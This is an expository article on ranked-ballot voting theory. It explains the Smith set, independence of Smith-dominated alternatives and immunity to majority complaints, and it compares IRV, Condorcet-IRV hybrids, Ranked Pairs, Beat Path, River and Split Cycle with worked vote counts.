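# The Smith set, independence of Smith-dominated alternatives and immunity to majority complaints: what they protect an election against

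## How ranked ballots are counted and how an election can be attacked

Voting theorists have proposed the Smith criterion, independence of Smith-dominated alternatives (ISDA) and immunity to majority complaints as requirements for elections in which voters rank the candidates and one candidate wins. All three use head-to-head comparisons. The Smith criterion requires the winner to come from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat every candidate outside the group. ISDA requires that candidates outside the Smith set make no difference to who wins. Immunity to majority complaints concerns a majority that ranked some loser above the winner and could therefore object to the result. It requires that the same ballots contain a chain of majorities, each at least as strong as the objecting one, leading from the winner back to that loser, which answers the objection.

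The Smith criterion came out of academic social choice theory in the early 1970s. Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, traces it to a 1973 paper by J. H. Smith. ISDA and immunity to majority complaints owe more to the election-methods mailing list, whose members were designing and comparing voting methods around 2000. One of them, Steve Eppley, proposed immunity to majority complaints. Much of the list's work built on Ranked Pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. According to Schulze (2003), another member, the method reached the list in 1997.

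### Pairwise counting

A ranked ballot lists the candidates in the voter's order of preference. Take an election with 100 voters and three candidates, adapted from Electowiki's *Maximize Affirmed Majorities*:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Left | Center | Right |
| 12 | Center | Left | Right |
| 8 | Center | Right | Left |
| 44 | Right | Center | Left |

To compare two candidates, the people counting ignore everyone else and check which of the two stands higher on each ballot. Center stands above Left on 12 + 8 + 44 = 64 ballots, and Left above Center on the other 36. Doing this for every pair gives the pairwise table, in which each number is the count of voters who rank the candidate in the row above the candidate in the column:

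| | over Left | over Center | over Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | – | 36 | 48 |
| Center | 64 | – | 56 |
| Right | 52 | 44 | – |

Center beats Left 64 to 36 and beats Right 56 to 44. Right beats Left 52 to 48. The margin of a pairwise majority is the difference between its two numbers, so the margins here are 28, 12 and 4. A candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such a candidate should win. Center is the Condorcet winner here and the only member of the Smith set. A Condorcet method is any method that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

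The median voter theorem, which Duncan Black proved in 1948, explains why the candidate in the middle comes out ahead. If the candidates can be placed on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they lie from her favorite on either side, then a Condorcet winner exists and is the median voter's favorite. *Condorcet Voting*, in the Democracy Reform Primer Series, proves this in a few lines. Voters whose own favorite is that candidate, or somebody further left, all prefer that candidate to any rival on the right, and they are more than half the electorate. The same argument applies to rivals on the left. In the example, if the voters line up by first choice, Left's 36 supporters come first, then Center's 20, then Right's 44, so the 50th and 51st voters both back Center.

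Preferences do not have to fit on a line, and then there may be no Condorcet winner at all. Electowiki also gives an election among Rock, Paper and Scissors:

- 40 voters rank Rock, Scissors, Paper
- 35 rank Scissors, Paper, Rock
- 25 rank Paper, Rock, Scissors

Scissors beats Paper 75 to 25, Rock beats Scissors 65 to 35, and Paper beats Rock 60 to 40. These results form a majority cycle, so each candidate loses to another and all three are in the Smith set. Whoever wins, at least 60 voters prefer the same loser to the winner. A Condorcet method therefore needs a further rule for cycles. Ranked Pairs accepts the majorities from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts Scissors over Paper, then Rock over Scissors, skips Paper over Rock, and elects Rock.

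The strength of a majority can be measured by its margin or by the number of voters on the winning side, usually called winning votes. The two measures always put the majorities in the same order if every voter ranks every candidate. When voters leave candidates unranked, the order can differ, and so can the winner. In an example from Green-Armytage's *Voting methods*, 45 voters rank only A, 12 rank only B, 14 rank B then C, and 29 rank C then B. A beats C 45 to 43, C beats B 29 to 26, and B beats A 55 to 45. By margins, the weakest majority in this cycle is A over C (a margin of 2), and discarding it leaves C undefeated. By winning votes, the weakest is C over B (29 voters), and discarding it leaves B undefeated.

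Cycles seem to be rare in practice. The Democracy Reform Primer Series cites a study by Graham-Squire and McCune of 185 American ranked-choice elections held between 2002 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. All but two had a Condorcet winner. However, none of those elections used a Condorcet method, and cycles might be more common under one, because one of the main ways to manipulate it is to create a cycle that the voters' true preferences do not contain.

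### Plurality and instant runoff

Most public elections for a single office do not use pairwise counts. Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. If the 100 voters each name their favorite, Right wins with 44 votes, ahead of Left with 36 and Center with 20.

Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting and the British call the alternative vote, counts ranked ballots in rounds. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next remaining candidate listed on it. This repeats until a candidate has a majority. In the example, Center has the fewest first places and is eliminated. Twelve of Center's ballots move to Left, who now has 48, and eight move to Right, who wins with 52.

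Right wins a majority in the final round, 52 to 48, but 56 of the 100 voters ranked Center above Right. IRV never compares the two because it eliminates Center, the only candidate who could beat Right, before the final round.

### Four threats

People tend to use words like "strategy" and "spoiler" for several different problems. Four of them need to be considered separately, because a voting method can protect well against one and offer little protection against another.

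Right's victory above is a **center squeeze**, in which a candidate who would beat every rival one to one is eliminated early for lack of first-place votes. Nobody has to plan it. Every ballot in the example is sincere, meaning that it states the voter's true ranking, and Left may be running for ordinary reasons. Quinn's *A voting theory primer for rationalists* (2018) distinguishes center squeeze from vote-splitting, in which a minor candidate takes votes from a similar major one. IRV handles vote-splitting fairly well, but a center squeeze occurs when the minor candidate gains more support.

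Quinn's *5 general voting pathologies* illustrates this with a simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida. Out of 1,000 voters, 490 rank Bush first, 489 Gore and 21 Nader. Bush wins under plurality. IRV eliminates Nader. Ten of his voters rank Gore next, five rank Bush next and six rank nobody else, so Gore wins 499 to 495. If 300 voters who ranked Gore first and Nader second swap the two, Nader has 321 first places and Gore has 189, so IRV eliminates Gore instead. A hundred of Gore's ballots then move to Bush, who beats Nader 590 to 410. Gore would still beat Bush 499 to 495 head to head, because no voter has changed their preference between them. The 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House followed the same pattern.

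**Misreported ballots** come from voters who deliberately submit a ranking other than their true one because they expect a better result from it. The two main techniques are *compromising* and *burying*, names that Green-Armytage traces to Blake Cretney's now-defunct website condorcet.org. Compromising means ranking an acceptable candidate higher than in one's true ranking, to stop a worse one. Burying means ranking a strong rival of one's favorite lower than in one's true ranking.

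Left's supporters have a reason to compromise in the 100-voter election, since IRV elects Right, their last choice. If nine of the 36 rank Center first, the first-round count is Right 44, Center 29, Left 27. Left is eliminated, its 27 remaining ballots move to Center, and Center wins 56 to 44. Under plurality, 25 of them would have to switch for Center to win. Either way, those voters get a result they prefer by abandoning their favorite, which is the familiar "lesser evil" vote. People confuse compromising with the center squeeze because the two are connected. The squeeze happens when voters are sincere, and some of them might avoid it by compromising.

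Burying is the characteristic weakness of Condorcet methods. In an example from Green-Armytage, 46 of 100 voters sincerely rank A first, B second and C last, while 44 sincerely rank B first, A second and C last. The other ten rank C first, with five putting A second and five putting B second.

A beats B 51 to 49 and beats C 90 to 10, so every Condorcet method elects A. If B's 44 supporters bury A by voting B, C, A, then C beats A 54 to 46, while A still beats B 51 to 49 and B still beats C 90 to 10. These majorities form a cycle, and the weakest is A over B, so Ranked Pairs skips it and elects B. Burying A would not have helped B under IRV, which does not count the lower places on a B supporter's ballot while B is still in the race.

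Burying does not always work, even under Ranked Pairs. Suppose Right's 44 supporters bury Center in the earlier election by voting Right, Left, Center. Left now beats Center 80 to 20, Center still beats Right 56 to 44, and Right still beats Left 52 to 48. Right's majority over Left is the weakest of the three, so Ranked Pairs elects Left, the candidate those 44 voters like least.

**Strategic nomination** means entering a candidate, or persuading one to withdraw, in order to change which *other* candidate wins. It changes the list of candidates rather than the ballots. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, opens with an example from when he was 12 and running for class treasurer against Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Under IRV, if all of Charlotte's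 voters had ranked Michelle second, Charlotte would have been eliminated and Michelle would have won 23 to 13.

IRV does not always prevent an added candidate from changing the winner, however. If Left is removed from the ballot in the 100-voter election, Center beats Right 56 to 44 under either plurality or IRV. A supporter of Right could therefore have changed the winner by quietly helping Left to run, even if everyone voted sincerely. A Condorcet method would have elected Center with or without Left. More generally, ISDA guarantees that adding a candidate outside the Smith set does not change the winner, but it gives no protection against a newcomer who enters the set. Quinn's primer describes the classic way of doing this in a legislature, the "poison pill." A would beat B in a straight vote, so B's supporters introduce an amendment C that can beat A but loses to B. This creates a cycle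 that includes C.

**Legitimacy attacks** are public claims, made after the count, that the winner or the voting method lacks a rightful majority mandate. Eppley set out the reasoning in a mailing-list post that Jameson (2013) quoted in a reply. If y wins although a majority ranked x above y, that majority can say that "majority rule" entitled x to finish ahead. If nobody can rebut them, the method is in danger, since a majority usually has the power to change it. Eppley thought it would be hard to placate them by citing the method's other merits, which they might not care about or understand. His example was Burlington, Vermont, which repealed IRV after electing a mayor even though more voters had ranked another candidate above him than below him. That is his reading of one repeal, and voters can also turn against a method or a mayor for other reasons.

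In the 100-voter election, the 56 voters who ranked Center above Right have this complaint if Right wins, whether because of an innocent squeeze or a planted candidate. If Center wins, no majority has a complaint. In a cycle, some majority has a complaint whoever wins, so a method can at best ensure that there is a good reply to it.

### What no method can rule out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that for practical purposes every voting method sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting her preferences. If a method uses no element of chance, allows at least three different candidates to win, and is not a dictatorship, then there is some set of preferences under which some voter gets a result she prefers by submitting a ballot other than her sincere one. A dictatorship here is a method under which one particular voter's favorite among the possible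 winners always wins.

The full proof is longer, but an example with three voters shows why the result holds for plurality, IRV and every Condorcet method. Let the first voter rank A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Suppose the method elects A, if necessary by a fixed tie-breaking rule. The second voter, who ranks A last, can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. If she moves C to the top of her ballot, two of the three ballots rank C first, and all of these methods elect a candidate ranked first by a majority. If the method had elected B, the third voter could gain in the same way by moving A to the top, and if it had elected C, the first voter could gain by moving B to the top.

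The theorem depends on voters being free to submit any ranking, as they are on real ballots. If everyone's preferences fitted on one left-right line, and the ballot allowed only rankings that fit it, voters could gain nothing by lying under a rule that elects the median voter's favorite. Right's supporters could not have submitted the ballot Right, Left, Center under that restriction, because it puts the middle candidate last.

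The theorem also covers only misreported ballots, not planted candidates, squeezes or what people say about the winner afterwards. It shows only that manipulation is possible in some election, so a method could be manipulable in most elections or in almost none. Quinn complains that voting theory has put too much effort into proving which criteria a method can or cannot meet, and would rather ask how often and how badly each method fails. That seems right for strategic voting, since the theorem has already settled whether manipulation is possible. Green-Armytage measures how often it is possible by the share of simulated elections open to coalitional manipulation, meaning that some group of voters who all prefer another candidate to the sincere winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots.

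Who would have to act matters a good deal. Tideman needed only Charlotte's cooperation. Compromising under IRV in the 100-voter election takes nine of Left's 36 supporters. In Green-Armytage's burying example, at least 42 of B's 44 supporters must take part before the false majority for C over A exceeds the real one for A over B, and they would need fairly good polling to know that it could work.

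They would also be taking a serious risk. If A's 46 supporters hear of the plan and retaliate by voting A, C, B, then C beats A 54 to 46 and beats B 56 to 44. C is then the Condorcet winner on the ballots as cast, so every Condorcet method must elect C, whom 90 of the 100 voters sincerely ranked last.

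## What the Smith criterion and independence of Smith-dominated alternatives require

A non-empty group of candidates is *dominant* if every member beats every candidate outside it. In the 100-voter election between Left, Center and Right, three groups are dominant. Center alone is dominant because Center beats both rivals, and Center and Right together are dominant because both beat Left. The group of all three is also dominant, because no candidate is outside it. The Smith set is the smallest dominant group, which here is Center alone.

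### Existence, uniqueness and a way to find it

The set of all candidates is dominant and finite, so at least one dominant group has no smaller one inside it. Suppose two dominant groups X and Y existed and neither contained the other. Then X would have a member x who is not in Y, and Y would have a member y who is not in X. But x would have to beat y because X is dominant, and y would have to beat x because Y is dominant, which is impossible. Brandt and Lederer (2021) use this argument in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* to show that, of any two dominant groups, one contains the other. The smallest dominant group is therefore unique, and it is called the Smith set.

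Equivalently, a candidate belongs to the Smith set exactly when a chain of head-to-head wins or ties leads from that candidate to each of the others. In the Rock, Paper, Scissors election, Rock loses to Paper but reaches it through Scissors, because Rock beats Scissors and Scissors beats Paper. Nobody outside the Smith set has a chain leading into it, because outsiders lose to every member. Every member x, however, can reach everybody. If x couldn't reach some candidates, each of them would have to beat x and every candidate x can reach, since otherwise a chain could go one step further. The unreached candidates would then form a dominant group that excludes x, which is impossible because the Smith set lies inside every dominant group.

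Anyone with the pairwise table can find the Smith set by hand:

1. Give each candidate one point for every rival they beat and half a point for every tie.
2. Start a group with a candidate who has the highest score.
3. Add every candidate who beats or ties somebody in the group, and repeat until there is nobody to add.

The top scorer is always in the Smith set, so the procedure can start there. If there are n candidates and k of them are in the Smith set, each member beats all n − k outsiders and scores at least n − k. An outsider can score only against the other outsiders, so it scores at most n − k − 1. Everyone added in step 3 also belongs in the set, because no outsider beats or ties a member. When the additions stop, every member of the group beats everyone outside it, so the group is dominant.

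For example, a newcomer, D, joins the Rock, Paper, Scissors election. Of Rock's 40 supporters, 21 now put D first and keep the rest of their ranking. Everyone else puts D last.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | D | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| 19 | Rock | Scissors | Paper | D |
| 35 | Scissors | Paper | Rock | D |
| 25 | Paper | Rock | Scissors | D |

D loses to each of the others 79 to 21, and the majorities among those three do not change. Rock, Paper and Scissors score two points each, and D scores none. Starting from Rock, step 3 adds Paper, who beats Rock, and then Scissors, who beats Paper. D beats nobody, so the Smith set is Rock, Paper and Scissors.

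### Where the set came from, and what to do about ties

The Smith set has several names because people kept rediscovering it. The economist Benjamin Ward described it in 1961. Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good proved that it exists and is unique, calling it the "Condorcet set". In *A Note on Condorcet Sets*, Good credits the starting idea to an informal suggestion by C. J. Goetz. His existence proof removes candidates one at a time and mistakenly assumes that a field with a smaller dominant group inside it always contains somebody who beats nobody. One of his own diagrams is a counterexample. In it, three candidates in a cycle each beat all three members of a second cycle, so everybody beats somebody. The theorem is still true, since the argument from finiteness does not need that assumption.

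The Smith criterion comes from a 1973 paper by John Smith that is mostly about point systems, which award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, and runoffs based on them. Smith wanted procedures that work for an electorate of any size. In particular, if a procedure ranks A above B in each of two electorates, it should still rank A above B when their ballots are pooled. Point systems have this property, but Holliday and Pacuit note in *Split Cycle* (2020) that no Condorcet method can guarantee that a candidate who wins in both electorates wins in the pool. It follows that no point system satisfies the Smith criterion. Smith's version required the members of any dominant group of candidates to finish ahead of everyone outside it. Peter Fishburn restated it in 1977 for the smallest dominant group.

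Thomas Schwartz studied the same set, along with a variant now called the Schwartz set, which differs only when some pair of candidates ties exactly. Members of the Smith set must beat every outsider, while the Schwartz set is built from *undominated* groups, meaning groups whose members no outsider beats. It contains everyone who belongs to an undominated group with no smaller undominated group inside it.

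Suppose 50 voters rank A, B, C, 25 rank B, C, A, and 25 rank C, A, B. A beats B 75 to 25, B beats C 75 to 25, and A ties C 50 to 50. The Smith set contains all three candidates, because A does not beat C and so is not a dominant group by itself. The Schwartz set contains only A, because no candidate beats A.

Electing A looks sensible here, but Holliday and Pacuit object to requiring every method to choose from the Schwartz set, since it can exclude a candidate because of a chain of majorities that starts from somebody who only tied with that candidate. Brandt and Lederer also set it aside, because it violates fairly mild conditions on consistency and strategic voting. The choice between the Smith and Schwartz sets matters for a committee of eight people, but the two sets differ only when there is an exact head-to-head tie, which is unlikely among thousands of voters.

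### Three consequences of the Smith criterion

A method satisfies the Smith criterion if its winner always belongs to the Smith set. The criterion implies three simpler requirements, each proved by finding a dominant group, which must contain the Smith set.

Any method that meets the Smith criterion also meets three other criteria. The Condorcet criterion, the defining requirement of a Condorcet method, requires electing the Condorcet winner when there is one. A Condorcet winner is a dominant group of one, so nobody else can be in the Smith set. The Condorcet loser criterion forbids electing a candidate who loses to every other candidate. The other candidates form a dominant group, so the loser is outside the Smith set. The mutual majority criterion applies when more than half of the voters rank every member of some group above everyone outside it, and it requires the winner to come from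 that group. Those voters are enough for every member to beat every outsider, so the group is dominant and contains the Smith set.

Plurality fails all three. Green-Armytage gives an election in which 45 voters rank A, B, C, 30 rank B, C, A, and 25 rank C, B, A. Plurality elects A, although the other 55 voters rank both B and C above A. IRV passes two of the three. It cannot elect a Condorcet loser, who would lose the final one-to-one count. It also cannot eliminate every member of a group that a majority ranks on top, because the last member left would have all of that majority's votes. But IRV fails the Condorcet criterion, and therefore the Smith criterion, as its choice of Right over Center showed.

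Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, satisfies the Condorcet criterion but fails the Smith criterion. If all 40 of Rock's supporters and one of Paper's put D first in the earlier election between Rock, Paper, Scissors and D, D still loses to everybody, now by 59 to 41. Rock's worst defeat is 60 to 40, Scissors's is 65 to 35 and Paper's is 75 to 25, so minimax elects D. It therefore also fails the Condorcet loser criterion and the mutual majority criterion, since 59 voters rank all three of the other candidates above D. The summary table in Green-Armytage's paper on hybrid methods incorrectly lists minimax as satisfying the Condorcet loser criterion, while his *Voting methods* page correctly lists it as failing.

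If there are no pairwise ties, the Smith criterion requires more than the Condorcet criterion only when there are at least four candidates. With three, either one candidate beats both of the others and must win under both criteria, or all three are in a cycle and neither criterion rules anyone out.

### Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives

ISDA requires that deleting a candidate outside the Smith set from every ballot never change the winner. Green-Armytage calls it Smith-IIA, after independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the much stronger requirement that deleting *any* losing candidate leave the winner in place. No method that follows the majority between two candidates can satisfy IIA. In the original Rock, Paper, Scissors election, if Rock wins, deleting Scissors makes Paper the winner. If Scissors wins, deleting Paper makes Rock the winner, and if Paper wins, deleting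 Rock makes Scissors the winner. ISDA allows such changes when the deleted candidate belongs to the Smith set.

Holliday and Pacuit prove in one line that ISDA implies the Smith criterion. If a method elected a candidate outside the Smith set, deleting that candidate would change the winner, which ISDA forbids.

Deleting a candidate outside the Smith set leaves the set unchanged. Its members still beat everyone else who remains, and no smaller group inside it can become dominant. Such a group would beat every remaining candidate outside it, and its members already beat the deleted candidate, as all members of the Smith set did. It would therefore have been dominant before the deletion, and the original set would not have been the smallest. Outsiders can be deleted one by one until only the Smith set is left, so a method that satisfies ISDA must elect whoever would have won if only the set's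 members had run.

Döring, Brill and Heitzig describe such criteria in *The River Voting Method* as safeguards against agenda manipulation, which means trying to change the outcome by changing which options people vote on. They protect against a planted candidate only if that candidate loses to every member of the existing Smith set, because a candidate who beats or ties any member joins the set.

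ISDA makes even major candidates harmless if they are outside the Smith set. In the 100-voter election, Right is outside it despite having the most first places. The guarantee assumes that voters rank the remaining candidates in the same order whether or not the outsider runs. A candidate who changes voters' minds about the others during a campaign could change the winner under any method.

The Smith criterion does not imply ISDA, as the counts with and without D show. Without D, the first-place count is Rock 40, Scissors 35, Paper 25. IRV eliminates Paper, whose ballots go to Rock, and Rock beats Scissors 65 to 35. With D in the race, 21 of the voters who had Rock first put D first instead, so the count is Scissors 35, Paper 25, D 21, Rock 19. IRV eliminates Rock first, and Rock's 19 ballots go to Scissors, who wins with 54.

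The rule "elect the member of the Smith set who survives longest under IRV" satisfies the Smith criterion by construction. But D's entry changes its winner from Rock to Scissors, even though D is outside the Smith set and 65 voters still prefer Rock to Scissors. The rule "delete everyone outside the Smith set, then run IRV" removes D before counting any first places, so it elects Rock whether or not D runs.

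The voters who gain from D's entry are Scissors's 35 supporters, who rank Rock below both Scissors and Paper. They don't have to misreport their preferences. They only need D to run and to appeal to enough of Rock's supporters. If only 19 of Rock's supporters had put D first, instead of 21, IRV would have eliminated D first and returned those ballots to Rock.

### The Condorcet-IRV hybrids and the other methods

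The two rules just compared belong to a family of four that combine pairwise comparison with IRV's eliminations. Green-Armytage names and defines them as follows.

- **Woodall's method** runs IRV to the end and elects the member of the Smith set who lasted longest.
- **Benham's method** first looks for a Condorcet winner. If there is none, it eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and looks again among those who remain, until it finds one.
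- **Smith-IRV** deletes everyone outside the Smith set and runs IRV on the rest.
- **Tideman's alternative method** deletes everyone outside the Smith set, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, recalculates the Smith set among those who remain, and repeats both steps until one candidate is left.

Benham's method always elects a member of the Smith set, although it never calculates the set. A candidate outside the set cannot be the Condorcet winner among the remaining candidates while any member is still in the race. Once only one member is left, that member beats every other remaining candidate and the count stops.

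D's entry changes the winner under Benham's method, as it does under Woodall's. Without D, Benham's method eliminates Paper and elects Rock, who beats Scissors. With D, it eliminates Rock and elects Scissors, who beats both Paper and D. Both methods therefore fail ISDA. Smith-IRV and Tideman's method satisfy it because they begin by deleting the candidates outside the Smith set.

The methods also differ in whether they keep checking pairwise results as they eliminate candidates. In another of Green-Armytage's examples, four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D; five rank them B, D, A, C; and six rank them C, D, A, B. All four candidates are in the Smith set, and D, with no first places, is eliminated first. Among the other three, A beats B 10 to 5 and C 9 to 6, so Benham's and Tideman's methods elect A. Woodall's method and Smith-IRV instead follow the IRV count, which next eliminates A,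 who has only four first places, and then elects B. The methods can disagree like this only when there is a cycle, and Green-Armytage expects all four to agree in the vast majority of elections.

Ranked Pairs and Beat Path, Markus Schulze's method of comparing chains of majorities between candidates, pass both criteria. No outsider has a majority over a member of the Smith set, so no cycle can include both. Outsiders therefore don't affect how these methods resolve a cycle among the members. Döring and colleagues use the same two facts to prove ISDA for River, a simplified relative of Ranked Pairs. Their proof requires a tie-breaking rule that keeps the remaining majorities in the same order after a candidate is deleted, since otherwise deleting an outsider could change the result through a tie.

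| Method | Condorcet | Condorcet loser | Mutual majority | Smith | ISDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| IRV | fails | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Minimax | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Woodall | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Benham | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Smith-IRV | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
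| Tideman's alternative | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Ranked Pairs | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Beat Path | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The difference between Woodall's method and Smith-IRV probably matters less than it appears to in the table. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate remains the Condorcet winner after any rival drops out, so every Condorcet method behaves as ISDA requires in that case. The two methods can elect different candidates only when there is a cycle or tie at the top and a candidate outside it changes the order of elimination.

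ISDA also has a drawback for these hybrids. Green-Armytage gives an election in which eight voters rank A, C, B, D, three rank B, A, C, D, seven rank C, B, D, A, and five rank D, B, A, C. D beats A 12 to 11, which is enough to put all four candidates in the Smith set, and both Smith-IRV and Tideman's method elect A. Now suppose two more people vote for A alone. A beats D 13 to 12, D drops out of the Smith set, and D's five ballots go to B before the first elimination. C is then eliminated instead of B, and B beats A 15 to 10. The two extra votes for A make A lose, which cannot happen under Woodall's or Benham's method. Ranked Pairs and Beat Path satisfy ISDA and avoid this problem, so ISDA alone does not cause it.

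### What the two criteria leave open

In the original Rock, Paper, Scissors election, the Smith set contains every candidate. Any winner therefore satisfies the Smith criterion, even Paper, whom 75 of the 100 voters rank below Scissors, and ISDA has no effect because there is no candidate outside the set to remove. For both criteria, membership in the set depends only on who beats whom, so a majority of one vote counts as much as a landslide.

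The Smith set can even contain a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Add Pebble to the election, immediately below Rock on every ballot:

- 40 voters rank Rock, Pebble, Scissors, Paper
- 35 rank Scissors, Paper, Rock, Pebble
- 25 rank Paper, Rock, Pebble, Scissors

All 100 voters prefer Rock to Pebble, so economists would call Pebble *Pareto-dominated*. Pebble still belongs to the Smith set because it beats Scissors 65 to 35, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock, which gives Pebble a chain of wins to every other candidate.

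A deliberately bad rule shows how little the criteria require in such a case. The rule deletes everyone outside the Smith set, then elects the remaining candidate with the fewest first places. It satisfies the Smith criterion, so it always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. It also satisfies ISDA, because after the deletion it uses only the voters' rankings of the members. Here it elects Pebble, who has no first places.

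Brandt and Lederer regard the Smith set's main disadvantage as tolerable: it can contain a Pareto-dominated candidate. A large electorate is unlikely to agree unanimously about any two candidates, and most real elections seem to have a Condorcet winner, in which case the Smith set contains nobody else. Some methods, such as Ranked Pairs and Beat Path, also avoid the problem because they never elect a Pareto-dominated candidate.

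Both criteria apply to the ballots cast, sincere or not, so strategic voters can enlarge the Smith set. In the earlier burying example, B's 44 supporters created a false cycle that enlarged the set from A alone to all three candidates. A method could then elect C, the sincere last choice of 90 voters, without violating either criterion.

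## What immunity to majority complaints requires

In the Rock, Paper, Scissors election, a majority ranked another candidate above the winner, whoever wins. That majority is 60 voters if Rock wins, 65 if Scissors wins and 75 if Paper wins. Only the complaint against Rock has a good answer, so immunity to majority complaints requires Rock to win.

Suppose Rock wins, and the 60 voters who ranked Paper above Rock object. The organizers can reply that 65 voters ranked Rock above Scissors and 75 ranked Scissors above Paper. Those two majorities lead from Rock back to Paper, and both are larger than the one complaining. If Scissors or Paper wins, the organizers have no reply as strong:

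| Winner | Complaint | Chain from the winner back | Weakest link | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60 rank Paper higher | Rock over Scissors (65), Scissors over Paper (75) | 65 | yes |
| Scissors | 65 rank Rock higher | Scissors over Paper (75), Paper over Rock (60) | 60 | no |
| Paper | 75 rank Scissors higher | Paper over Rock (60), Rock over Scissors (65) | 60 | no |

A candidate X is *immune* if, for every candidate Y who beats X, there is a chain of majorities from X to Y, each at least as strong as Y's majority over X. A method satisfies immunity to majority complaints if its winner is always immune. You can check by hand whether X is immune by taking each Y who beats X, crossing out every majority weaker than Y's over X, and seeing whether the remaining majorities still lead from X to Y.

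### How immunity extends the Smith criterion

If links of any strength counted, Paper would pass too, since a chain leads from Paper back to Scissors. When no two candidates tie, the candidates who can answer every complaint this way are exactly the members of the Smith set, because those are the candidates with a chain to every rival. Döring and colleagues therefore present immunity as the natural extension of the Smith set to majorities of different sizes.

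Immunity implies the Smith criterion. If X is outside the Smith set, every member of the set beats X, and no chain leads from X into the set, so those complaints cannot be answered and X is not immune. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is therefore the only immune candidate.

Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* (2002) also considers a weaker and a stronger requirement. Under *weak immunity*, X is acceptable if every Y who beats X loses to somebody else by at least as much as Y beats X. D, the minimax winner, lost to Rock, Paper and Scissors by 59 to 41 each, but is weakly immune because each of those three loses to another by at least 60 to 40. D is not immune in the ordinary sense, because D beats nobody and so no chain leads from D to anyone.

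*Strong immunity* also covers complaints that are chains of majorities. If a chain leads from Y to X through other candidates, a chain at least as strong must lead back from X to Y, even when Y does not beat X directly.

### Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and River

Four methods that elect only immune candidates can still disagree. The following example uses a pattern from Holliday and Pacuit's *Split Cycle*. Suppose 100 voters rank all of A, B, C and D, and the head-to-head results, from strongest to weakest, are as follows.

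| Majority | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 56 | 44 |
| C over D | 55 | 45 |
| B over D | 54 | 46 |
| C over B | 53 | 47 |
| D over A | 52 | 48 |
| A over C | 51 | 49 |

Split Cycle finds the weakest majority in each cycle, then discards all of these majorities together. Every candidate who does not lose by a remaining majority wins. There are three cycles here. In A over B over D over A, the weakest majority is D over A. In both A over C over D over A and A over C over B over D over A, it is A over C. With those two majorities discarded, nobody defeats A or C, so both win.

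The Split Cycle winners are exactly the candidates immune to majority complaints. Split Cycle discards Y's majority over X when it is the weakest majority in some cycle, or tied for weakest. The other majorities in that cycle form a chain from X to Y, each at least as strong as Y's majority over X, and this chain is an answer to Y's complaint. Two members of the election-methods list had already described almost the same rule, Eppley in 2000, measuring majorities by winning votes, and Heitzig in 2004. Holliday and Pacuit learned of this after submitting their paper.

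Split Cycle can leave several winners, so an election for one office also needs a tiebreaking rule. Holliday and Pacuit suggest announcing the undefeated candidates separately from the result of any tiebreak, because they argue that a sole undefeated candidate has a stronger mandate than one who wins by tiebreak. The polling website stablevoting.org does this.

Ranked Pairs goes down the table and accepts A over B, C over D, B over D and C over B. It skips D over A because that would complete a cycle with A over B and B over D. Finally, it accepts A over C. No candidate has an accepted majority over A, so A wins, and the full order of finish is A, C, B, D.

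River, which Heitzig proposed on the mailing list in 2004 according to Electowiki, works like Ranked Pairs but also skips any majority against a candidate who already has an accepted defeat. It accepts A over B and C over D, then skips B over D and C over B because D and B already have accepted defeats. It accepts D over A, which completes no cycle now that B over D has been skipped. It skips A over C, which would complete a cycle with C over D and D over A. C wins as the only candidate without an accepted defeat.

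Beat Path finds the strongest chain from each candidate to each other candidate, where a chain is as strong as its weakest link. In this table, each number is the strength of the strongest chain from the candidate in the row to the one in the column:

| | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| B | 52 | – | 51 | 54 |
| C | 52 | 53 | – | 55 |
| D | 52 | 52 | 51 | – |

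C's chain to A has strength 52 and A's chain to C has strength 51, so C finishes above A even though A beat C head to head. C's chains to B and D are also stronger than their chains to C, so C wins, and the order of finish is C, A, B, D. Beat Path satisfies strong immunity because its winner always has a chain to each rival at least as strong as the rival's chain back.

Ranked Pairs gives a short proof that every election has an immune candidate. The accepted majorities contain no cycle, so at least one candidate, X, has no accepted majority against them. (If every candidate had one, following them backwards would lead back to a candidate already visited.) Suppose Y beats X. Ranked Pairs must have skipped that majority because the majorities it had already accepted formed a path from X to Y. Each majority on that path is at least as strong as Y's majority over X, so Y's complaint is answered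 and X is immune.

The same proof works for River. River's extra rule skips only majorities against candidates who have already lost, so it never skips a majority against the winner.

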